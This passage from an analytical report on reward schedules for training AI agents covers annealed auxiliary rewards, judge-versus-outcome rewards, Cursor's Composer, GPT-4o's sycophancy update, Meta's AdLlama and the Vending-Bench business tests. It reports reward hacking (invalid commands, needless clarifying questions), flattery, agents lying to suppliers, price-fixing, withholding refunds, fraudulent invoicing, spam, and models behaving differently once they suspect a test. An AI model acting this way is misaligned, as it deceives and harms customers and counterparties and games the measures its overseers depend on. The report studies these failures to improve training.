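where *s* is the dense reward and *R* is the result of the match, which counts only at the last step. The coefficient *α* fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, so 1 − *α* corresponds to the outcome weight *w*. The shift took 1,000 rounds of training in the football game and 500 in the others. In a typical run, agents received the dense reward for only 10 to 15 per cent of training.

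Bansal and his co-authors then matched these agents against others that had received the full dense reward and the match result throughout. The agents played 800 matches at various points in training, and those with the annealed reward won clearly in both sumo and football. The sumo agents that kept the dense reward had learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. In football, the defender stayed upright but did not defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which made it easy to stop.

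The size of the rewards helps explain this. A humanoid earned 5 points for each step it stayed upright, so standing for about 200 steps earned as much as a win. The experiment tested only this permanent mixture of rewards, and a much smaller standing bonus might have done no harm.

Bansal and colleagues kept two other bonuses throughout training. The football defender earned 500 points for touching the ball and 500 for finishing on its feet, but only if it had stopped the shot. These bonuses work like the gates described earlier, since the agent can't earn them without achieving the result.

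The experiment is a useful precedent, but its outcomes were much easier to collect than those of a real service. Each round of training used 409,600 steps of simulated play, so 500 rounds came to about 205 million steps. Results were available from the simulator without delay or error. A formula, not a judge, calculated the dense reward from the body's position and movement.

### Kimi K2.5 and its temporary bonuses

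Zhang considers Moonshot's Kimi the clearest public example of training a language model to coordinate other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, explains why the reward needed both temporary bonuses mentioned earlier. The bonus for parallel work countered the main model's tendency to do everything itself, and the bonus for finished sub-tasks discouraged it from starting sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. A model might still earn the second bonus by handing out trivial sub-tasks, which is a good reason to gradually reduce both to zero, as the developers did. Kimi's announcement describes this as a staged method that encourages parallel work early in training and gradually shifts the focus to task success.

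The developers also limited the number of "critical steps" the model could take, and this encouraged parallel work without a bonus. To count them, they divided an attempt into stages and added up

steps by the main model + steps by the slowest sub-agent

for each stage. If the main model takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31. Splitting the 30-step job into two 15-step jobs reduces this to 16. Adding an idle sub-agent changes nothing.

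Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. On searches that needed a lot of separate information, the team of agents was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and had an F1 score of 79.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for the single agent. These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they don't measure the effect of annealing. The model might have learned to use sub-agents because of the limit on critical steps, even without the bonuses. To find out, the developers would have to compare this run with one that never had the bonuses and one that kept them throughout.

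Moonshot calls the remaining part of the reward a "task-level outcome". It measures the success and quality of the model's solution to a training task, so it is not an outcome reward in the sense used here.

### A harmless-looking bonus that ruined training

Wang tested annealing much more directly. Most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a household task. The agent earned 10 points for success and nothing for failure. Successes were rare at first, so Wang added a bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next, such as its location. A program compared each prediction with what the agent then observed, so this auxiliary reward did not involve a judge either.

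The bonus was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the total for an attempt could not exceed 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success.

Even so, every ALFWorld run that kept this bonus with the usual normalisation and no special safeguards collapsed. In the main run, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate reached 34.4 per cent after 25 updates, began a steady decline at about update 45 and was zero by update 85. The agents had learned to keep their surroundings unchanged because this made the next observation easiest to predict.

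When Wang replayed a collapsed agent built on a smaller model, it visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent, so it looked well behaved apart from failing to finish the job.

### Why a smaller coefficient may change nothing

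The cause was group normalisation, the division by the standard deviation that had also pushed Turtel and colleagues' forecaster towards certainty. For each attempt in a group, the training program calculates

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)

where *R* is the attempt's reward and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, *A*, determines how strongly training reinforces the attempt.

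Suppose all four attempts at a task fail, so their only rewards are small bonuses. The table shows what happens if the developer then cuts the bonus to a tenth of its original size.

| Attempt | Full bonus | Full bonus minus average | A tenth of the bonus | A tenth, minus average | *A* in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.002 | −0.003 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.004 | −0.001 | −0.45 |
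| 3 | 0.06 | +0.01 | 0.006 | +0.001 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.08 | +0.03 | 0.008 | +0.003 | +1.34 |

When all four attempts fail, only the bonus affects *A*. Cutting the bonus makes both the differences and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so *A* stays the same. If the first attempt had succeeded and earned another 10 points, its *A* would be 1.73 and the other three would all be close to −0.58, because the bonus has almost no influence when one of the attempts succeeds.

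In general, if every attempt fails and earns *C* + *λs*, where *λ* is the coefficient and *s* is the bonus before scaling, then *A* is approximately

(s − average s) / (standard deviation of s)

and *λ* has disappeared. This holds as long as the bonus accounts for most of the differences between attempts. Wang's agents also paid a small penalty for invalid actions, which would take over if *λ* became small enough. At exactly zero, the bonus has no effect at all.

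The agents therefore fell into a loop. In failed groups, they earned reward for being predictable. This made them succeed less often, which led to more failed groups. Wang trained agents with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and confirmed that the value made little difference. All three runs ended with a success rate of 1 per cent or less.

### Early and late annealing

The next table compares ways to prevent the collapse. Each figure is the average success rate over the last six checks of a run with the 4-billion-parameter model.

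| Training run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
| Constant bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus with slow annealing | 0.0% |
| Bonus with fast annealing | 40.1% |
| Constant bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Constant bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |

With slow annealing, the coefficient had fallen only from 0.1 to about 0.068 when the agent's behaviour began to worsen at around update 57. The coefficient was below 0.01 for roughly the last 30 updates, but the agent never recovered. Fast annealing followed the same curve but reached zero during the early improvement, before the decline could begin.

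Training without dividing by the standard deviation prevents collapse if a developer does it from the start, but it did not help an agent that had already collapsed. Wang trained another collapsed agent this way for 50 more updates, and its success rate stayed at zero. Once every attempt fails, all attempts get the same task reward, so nothing pushes the agent back towards doing the task.

Fast annealing was much better than slow annealing but no better than leaving out the bonus. Each annealing result comes from a single run. Three runs without a bonus ended between 39.1 and 51.6 per cent, so the fast run's 40.1 per cent could reflect ordinary variation or lasting harm. Without the division, a run with the bonus reached 51.6 per cent and one without it reached 52.6 per cent, so the bonus did not help there either.

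The same arithmetic applies to a judge. Suppose an agent writes four sign-up pages, ten people visit each one, and 5 per cent of visitors register on average. About 13 per cent of the time, no page gets a registration, so the outcomes are equal and only the judge's scores determine which pages training reinforces. With normalisation, the judge has as much influence in those groups at *w* = 0.99 as at *w* = 0.1. A developer who raised *w* gradually might think that outcomes now determined what training reinforced, when the judge's scores still did so in about one group in eight.

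A judge might not cause the same collapse. It depends on whether the agent can raise the judge's score by doing things that reduce sign-ups. In another of Wang's runs, the agent received random rewards that it had no way to raise, with the same spread as the prediction bonus. Its success rate fell to 23.4 per cent but did not collapse permanently. The simplest precaution for a developer who mixes a judge with outcomes is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. Another is to give the judge a weight of exactly zero in groups where every outcome is the same.

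Wang also tested a rule that raised an alarm once the agent's choices had become less varied, its predictions were at least 95 per cent accurate, and its attempts used at least 95 per cent of the permitted steps. The alarm came 13, 53 and 73 updates before three further collapses, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs. A developer could use a rule like this to remove an auxiliary reward as soon as the alarm is raised, instead of waiting for a fixed schedule to finish. A rule for rewards from a judge would need different warning signs, such as scores close to the maximum while outcomes stay flat.

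### Keeping a judge until late in training

Some developers keep the auxiliary reward for much longer. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan, 2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model as an agent that searches documents and answers questions requiring several facts. The main reward compared the agent's answer with a known answer. A separate AI model judged whether the agent had found enough information and scored its reasoning. Another reward encouraged the agent to correct wrong answers and penalised it for replacing right ones with wrong ones.

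The researchers expected that the agent might learn to satisfy the judge and neglect accuracy. They therefore multiplied all the auxiliary rewards by

a = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T) / 10))

where *t* is the current update and *T* is the total number of updates. In a run of 500 updates, *a* is 0.99 at update 400, 0.5 at update 450 and 0.01 at update 500. The judge thus keeps nearly all its influence for the first four fifths of training and loses it in the last fifth. A straight-line schedule would have halved its influence by update 250.

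The late switch may be less risky here than elsewhere. The reward for a correct answer had full weight from the start, so the agent never trained on the judge's opinion alone. The judge also saw the correct answer when it decided whether the agent had found enough information, which makes it harder to mislead. With a less informed judge, the agent could learn to exploit the judge before a late switch. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, chatbots learned to deceive a judge within several hundred to a thousand updates.

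The trained agent gave exactly the right answer more often than Search-R1, an earlier system trained only on whether its answers were correct. On four sets of questions, the agent scored 41.0, 52.8, 19.4 and 44.0 per cent, while Search-R1 scored 37.4, 47.6, 16.2 and 40.2. But He and colleagues also taught the agent to review its answers, gave more weight to difficult questions and filtered the training data, so the improvement can't be credited to the schedule or even to the judge.

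The researchers also noticed that, after normalisation, five attempts with rewards from 0.8 to 1.0 produce the same values of *A* as five attempts with rewards from 0 to 0.2, if the gaps between rewards are the same in both groups. They responded by giving difficult questions more weight. They also dropped questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. This also helps by removing the questions on which a judge could otherwise keep its full influence while its weight is being reduced.

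### Comparing schedules in opposite directions

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared two linear schedules on school mathematics problems. A "hard" reward gave the model a point for the correct answer, plus a small bonus for using the right format. A "continuous" reward used a formula that gave credit for features including a nearly correct number, confident wording and signs of step-by-step reasoning.

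One schedule moved from the continuous reward to the hard reward between updates 50 and 150 of a 200-update run, and the other moved in the opposite direction.

| Reward | Correct answers | Average reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard throughout | 40% | 0.287 |
| Continuous throughout | 28% | 0.589 |
| Continuous, then hard | 33% | 0.588 |
| Hard, then continuous | 33% | 0.589 |

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that mixed rewards make training faster and more stable. The hard reward gave the highest accuracy, and the schedule that ended with it was the least stable of the four runs by the paper's measure. The model trained on the continuous reward earned about twice as much reward as the one trained on the hard reward but solved fewer problems, which suggests that it learned to satisfy the easier parts of the reward formula.

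Sahoo's result is weak evidence against schedules in general. Sahoo trained each version once and tested it on 100 problems, so the gap between 33 and 40 per cent is only about one standard error. The hard-reward model also improved quickly, so it probably solved enough problems from the start to learn without an auxiliary reward. Bansal and colleagues' humanoids needed one because they could not win until they had learned to stand.

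### Limiting a reward model instead of removing it

A developer can keep the extra information from a judge but limit which comparisons the judge affects. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues did this for mathematics in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) with a method called HERO, which combines a program that checks the final answer with a reward model that gives a graded score.

The checking programs and the reward model both made mistakes when tested on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically. The best checking program accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4 per cent of the right ones. With a low pass mark, the reward model accepted 91.7 per cent of the right answers but also 46.4 per cent of the wrong ones. Raising the pass mark made it accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

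Tao and his co-authors found that simply blending the two rewards tended to make training unstable and removed the benefit of combining them. HERO instead separates the attempts at each problem into those the program accepts and those it rejects. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each group. Rejected answers get a reward between −*α* and *α*, and accepted answers get one between 1 − *β* and 1 + *β*. For a rejected answer, the formula is

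reward = −α + 2α × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where the lowest and highest scores are those of the rejected answers. Accepted answers have a corresponding formula.

Suppose the reward model gives each of four answers a score out of 10. The next table compares a weighted sum that gives the program a weight of 0.2 with HERO when *α* and *β* are both 0.1.

| Answer | Program's verdict | Reward model's score | Weighted sum | HERO |
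|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rejected | 7 | 0.56 | 0.1 |
| B | Rejected | 2 | 0.16 | −0.1 |
| C | Accepted | 3 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| D | Accepted | 6 | 0.68 | 1.1 |

The weighted sum ranks A above C, even though the program rejected A and accepted C. This can't happen with HERO as long as *α* and *β* add up to less than 1. A weighted sum also avoids the problem if both scores run from 0 to 1 and the program's weight is above 0.5, but if a developer starts with a low outcome weight and raises it gradually, the weight will be below that level for part of the training.

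HERO also gives problems where the reward model's scores vary a lot up to four times as much weight as problems where they hardly vary. On tests with answers that are hard to verify, a small model trained with HERO scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained with the program alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. This is fairly good evidence that a flawed judge can usefully supplement an accurate check if the check has priority.

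This protection can fail when the program rejects every attempt. HERO still ranks those attempts by the reward model's scores, so the agent has something to learn from. If training then divides by the standard deviation, *α* cancels out, just as *λ* did in Wang's experiments, and the reward model's scores alone determine what the agent learns from that group. Tao and colleagues still got good results, possibly because their reward model could recognise a partly correct solution, whereas predicting the next observation did little to help Wang's agents finish a household task.

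HERO would also be hard to apply to sign-ups, because chance would put many pages in the wrong group, just as it causes errors with a gate. A page that did well by chance would then rank above a better one, no matter how much higher the judge scored the better page.

### How close these experiments come to replacing a judge with outcomes

The table sets out what each schedule removed and what it left in place.

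| Study | Reward that fades | Reward that remains | When it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Formula for balance and movement | Result of a simulated match | Over the first 10–15% of training |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Bonuses for starting sub-agents and finishing sub-tasks | Score on the training task | During training, on an unspecified schedule |
| Wang, fast annealing | Automatic check of predictions | Success at a simulated household task | During the early period of improvement |
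| He and colleagues | Judge's scores and a bonus for corrections | Match with a known answer | In the last fifth of a 500-update run |
| Sahoo, continuous to hard | Formula for several features of the answer | Match with a known answer | Between 25% and 75% of the way through |

Only He and colleagues' schedule shifts weight from a judge to an executable check. The other four are analogies, because they remove a formula or an automatic bonus rather than a judge. HERO combines a reward model with a check, but its limits on the reward model stay the same throughout training.

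The sports and household experiments also differ from the website case in why they needed an auxiliary reward. The researchers could measure success exactly and immediately, but they added the auxiliary reward because success was rare. Such a reward is no longer needed once the agent succeeds regularly, and both Bansal's and Wang's results support removing it early. A website owner may need a judge because a week of sign-ups is too noisy to show which page is better. That problem remains until enough people have visited, even if the agent improves, and none of these experiments tested a schedule that waits for enough visits.

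## Evidence from products and businesses in use

Several companies already train or test AI models on what real users, readers and customers do. Unlike simulated users, whose behavior follows a formula, these people act for their own purposes. But the companies chose what to measure and publish, and only some compared their results with a control group.

### Training a coding agent on its users' reactions

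Cursor sells a code editor with an agent, Composer, that writes and changes code on request. Like other coding agents, Composer learns mainly in simulated programming environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how the company also trains it on real use in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that a model simulating the user would introduce errors.

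Cursor trains its Composer model in rounds of about five hours. In each round, Cursor releases a version of the model, and the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automatic tests on the new version and releases it only if nothing has become much worse.

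The speed matters because the rewards come from the version the company is updating, or nearly the same one. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's behaviour would be harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the rewards are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch, which a website with 1,000 visitors a day could not collect quickly enough.

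Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, a randomised comparison between groups of users. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often, and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor's post omits the sample size, the margin of error, how long an edit had to last, and whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If users had kept 70 per cent of edits before, the 2.28 per cent gain would raise that to 71.6 per cent if relative, or 72.3 per cent if in percentage points.

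An edit that stays in the code is an outcome in this report's sense, because it depends on what the user did with the work. Dissatisfied messages are closer to a judgement, since a person or program has to decide which messages express dissatisfaction.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer uses tools by sending commands in a set format. In the case of missing outcomes mentioned earlier, Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid command, and Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail.

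Cursor's training discarded examples with broken commands, so it could not reinforce those commands directly. The agent probably came to issue them more often because training made failed attempts less likely. That raised the probability of other behaviour, including broken commands, which training never penalised. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

In the other incident, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This was subtler because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not changed the reward function.

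Suppose, for example, that an agent earns 1 point for an edit the user keeps, loses 1 point for a rejected edit and gets nothing for a question. If the user would keep the edit 40 per cent of the time, editing scores −0.2 points on average, so the agent scores higher by asking a question, even when the request is clear. If the developer deducts 0.3 points for each question, editing scores higher whenever the chance that the user keeps the edit is above 35 per cent. A larger deduction would also discourage questions that users need, so the developer has to watch both rates. Jackson and colleagues do not give the actual rewards or describe the change they made.

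### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues say that reward hacking is a bigger risk in training on live use, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they also think it is harder for a model to succeed at than in a simulation, where cheating raises its score, because real users want their work done and are less forgiving. In their view, each attempted hack also reveals a flaw that the company can fix.

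Cursor's own incidents support this only in part. Users presumably disliked the broken commands and needless questions, but the reward did not reflect this, because Cursor threw away the examples with broken commands and did not penalise the questions. The post does not explain how staff found the broken commands. They noticed the excessive questions by monitoring the rate of edits, which Cursor tracked separately from the reward. A developer can also track a separate measure in a simulation.

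The post also argues that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want.

Users can only react to what they notice. Broken commands interrupt their work immediately, but a security hole may stay in the code for months, and a measure based on whether edits are kept would count the edit containing it as a success. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests suggest that unnoticed faults are common in large programs, and developers who no longer read all the code their agents write are less able to find them. The claim that users are unforgiving is therefore most convincing for failures that annoy them at once and least convincing for behaviour they enjoy.

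### What longer tasks do to the signal

Most of Composer's tasks are short, and Cursor usually learns the user's reaction within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. They expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will evaluate a complete result instead of a single edit.

An agent that reports back every ten minutes can get 30 reactions from the user in five hours, while one that works alone for the whole five hours gets only one. That single reaction is better evidence of whether the job succeeded, but training has to spread it over many more steps, which brings in the attribution problems described earlier. Cursor may also have replaced the version of the agent that did the work by the time the user responds, in which case it would lose the advantage of fresh rewards.

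Cursor could release new versions less often, which would slow learning, or let a judge score the intermediate steps until the user returns, which would bring back judge bias. The company has said it is adapting its training to these longer tasks but has not published a solution.

### When users reward flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

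OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, and their relative weights affect how the models behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably encouraged flattery too.

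Adding a useful reward can make a flattering answer score higher overall than an honest one. For example, the primary reward might give the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once the weight on thumbs ratings exceeds one third. Below that point, a developer could raise the weight several times without changing which answer gets the higher reward. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

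OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent the mistake. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

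The A/B test used random assignment but still failed to detect the model's sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If training makes a model better at winning approval, the model will score higher on a test of approval. OpenAI needed a measure that flattery could not raise. It has since said it will test for sycophancy in its release process, and may block a release over expert concerns even when the A/B results are good.

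### Is approval an outcome?

A thumbs-up usually belongs with judge rewards, because users usually press the button just after reading the response, before acting on it. Silver and Sutton call this kind of rating prejudgement. It has some features of an outcome reward, since it comes from a real person and the model cannot write to the database that stores it. But the model can still influence the rating by writing a more pleasant answer, which may not help the user.

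Whether a thumbs-up records an outcome depends on what the user wanted and when they respond. For a joke or a bedtime story, enjoyment is most of the goal, and a thumbs-up records it fairly directly. For advice about leaving a job, the important results arrive months later. A thumbs-up can still record an outcome if the user gives it after trying the advice, as in Silver and Sutton's cake recipe example.

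Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment showed that good ratings can fall sharply once people learn the facts. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be a better target, although a user who becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot might also report long-term satisfaction.

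The episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Retraining the model without the thumbs reward, and changing nothing else, would have given a clearer answer.

### Training a model on advertising clicks

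Meta has published a more rigorous test of training on user behaviour. Its Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses up to five per advertisement. The tool's earlier model was trained to imitate selected examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a new model, AdLlama, to write text that gets more clicks.

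The researchers began with old advertisements that had run in several versions, with different text but the same image, title and target audience. For each pair of versions, they marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click), then trained a reward model to predict which of two texts would do better. Comparing pairs worked better than predicting each text's click-through rate separately, because the model mostly had to rank similar texts.

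Next, they trained AdLlama to maximise

reward model's score − β × (change from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

The first penalty keeps AdLlama's writing close to the imitation model's. The second was needed because training without it produced texts that were too long.

During training, AdLlama's reward came from a model that predicted from each text how well it would perform, not from clicks on AdLlama's own texts. This report calls that a judge reward. Unlike an ordinary judge, this model was trained on the behaviour of millions of people instead of a written rubric or another model's judgments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they completed only one round of training on old data, and they suggest using the results of AI-written advertisements in later rounds.

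Meta then measured the outcome in an A/B test. Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, it randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with about 3.1 per cent for the others, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 13 per cent for that increase, so the improvement is probably real but its size is quite uncertain.

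Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their advertisements, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8 for those without it, though not more advertisements. This is some evidence that they liked its suggestions. The additional versions may also explain part of the extra clicks, because Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best and had more to select from.

### What clicks leave out

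Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which most of these advertisers want. They chose clicks because purchases are rare and therefore much noisier. Suppose 3.1 per cent of views lead to a click, and one click in 50 leads to a purchase. Detecting the same relative improvement in purchases would then take about 50 times as many views, according to the sample-size formula given earlier.

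The test counted clicks, views, advertisements and versions, but did not measure whether people bought the product, returned it or felt misled. A text that exaggerates a discount can attract clicks from people who leave as soon as they see the price. El and Zou's experiments with simulated customers suggest that training a model for persuasion can increase misrepresentation even when the model is instructed to be accurate. Meta's results do not show that AdLlama did this. Advertisers also had to approve every text, so they could reject false claims about their products.

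The paper lists other qualities that the reward did not measure, including creativity, following the advertiser's instructions about tone, and the variety of advertisements that Facebook users see. A single advertiser's results cannot reveal a loss of variety. If every advertiser adopts the same successful style, each may gain at first, but readers may grow tired of all the advertisements.

Cursor dealt with noise by collecting huge batches of users' reactions to the current model's own work, while Meta trained a judge on old outcomes and then checked the finished model against new ones. Meta's approach suits a business that cannot expose thousands of users to every version of a model. But the judge learned from texts people had written, so it may misjudge the unusual texts a model produces after long training.

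### Agents judged by the money they make

Profit seems like a natural outcome reward for an agent that runs a business. In 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They instructed it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business came close to success but also failed in curious ways.

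People have caused serious problems for later shops. Andon Labs also supplied the technology for an AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. It started with $1,000 and, Futurism reports, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. The bank balance reflected these failures accurately, however the agent judged its own decisions.

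Andon Labs also built a simulated version, which allows models to be compared under the same conditions. Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that every model tested had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery dates or got into long, irrelevant arguments with itself. Even models that usually made a profit had such runs, so a single good run revealed little about a model.

*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, handles refund requests and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go bankrupt. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts.

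Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September 2026. The balances in the table come from runs where each agent worked alone. The descriptions of how the agents behaved also draw on the Arena, a version where several agents run competing vending machines at the same place.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
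| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

These averages come from only five or six runs per model, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. A simulated year cost $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. That is affordable for an evaluation but would be very expensive for the thousands of attempts that training requires.

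### Did dishonesty pay?

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soft drink but told a new supplier that it currently paid $1.00, a discounted price its existing supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

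Such tactics can raise the balance. Refusing a legitimate refund also saves money directly, and the simulated customer cannot sue or warn others. The bank balance is correct in each case, but it includes money the agent should not have gained.

Yet the most profitable model in the table was also the most honest. Other results are consistent with this. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in a set of five Arena games, after calling the practice unethical and illegal in the same run. It finished behind both its competitors there. Working alone, it also earned less than the older Opus 4.7.

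Press coverage sometimes made cheating look more profitable than it was. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* linked Opus 5's record balance to invented supplier bids, broken agreements with rivals and ignored complaints. But TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reported that Opus 5 set the $11,182 record in the solo part of the test, where it had no rivals to collude with. In the Arena round, it finished second to GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $7,000 against $7,400.

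Some evidence points in the other direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Comparisons between models cannot establish whether honesty caused the lower earnings, because the models also differ in planning and negotiating skill. A better test would run the same model many times with and without a program that blocks false claims. Vending-Bench evaluates finished models, so it does not show what they would learn from being trained on profit.

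Some agents may also behave differently because they recognise that the people they deal with are simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of a simulation. The newer Fable 5.2 recognised more of the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, it recalled details of how the benchmark calculates sales and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it came 12th.

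### Real money and the value of doing nothing

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

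| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

*AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports that all 15 AI-run businesses lost money and that the winner sold nothing. It also reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would give the highest profit, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

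This outcome would have been a poor reward for training. Astra's five businesses lost $18, $30, $64, $81 and $254. If training subtracts the average from each result, the business that lost $18 gets +71 and the one that lost $254 gets −165, so the model learns to spend less. An agent that never opened a shop would have scored higher than all 15 businesses. Real companies often lose money for months while they find customers, and 77 hours is too short to distinguish a promising business from a hopeless one. Rewarding sales instead would give Claude credit for its activity, but an agent could then increase its reward by making sales at a loss.

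The choice of financial measure can also determine whether an agent is rewarded for fraud. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The researchers cancelled the invoices.

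A reward based on the value of invoices sent would have ranked Qwen clearly first. Qwen earned nothing under a reward based on money received, but only because nobody had paid before the researchers intervened. A business using such an agent would need to prohibit false invoices outright, since some recipients of a convincing bill do pay.

### Judges gamed in a working product

Agents can also game their scores in products where nobody changes the underlying model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a report from September 2026, describes several months of automatic prompt improvement for agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and assess code. An AI model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions, an AI judge or another automatic measure scored the results, and the program kept the versions that scored best.

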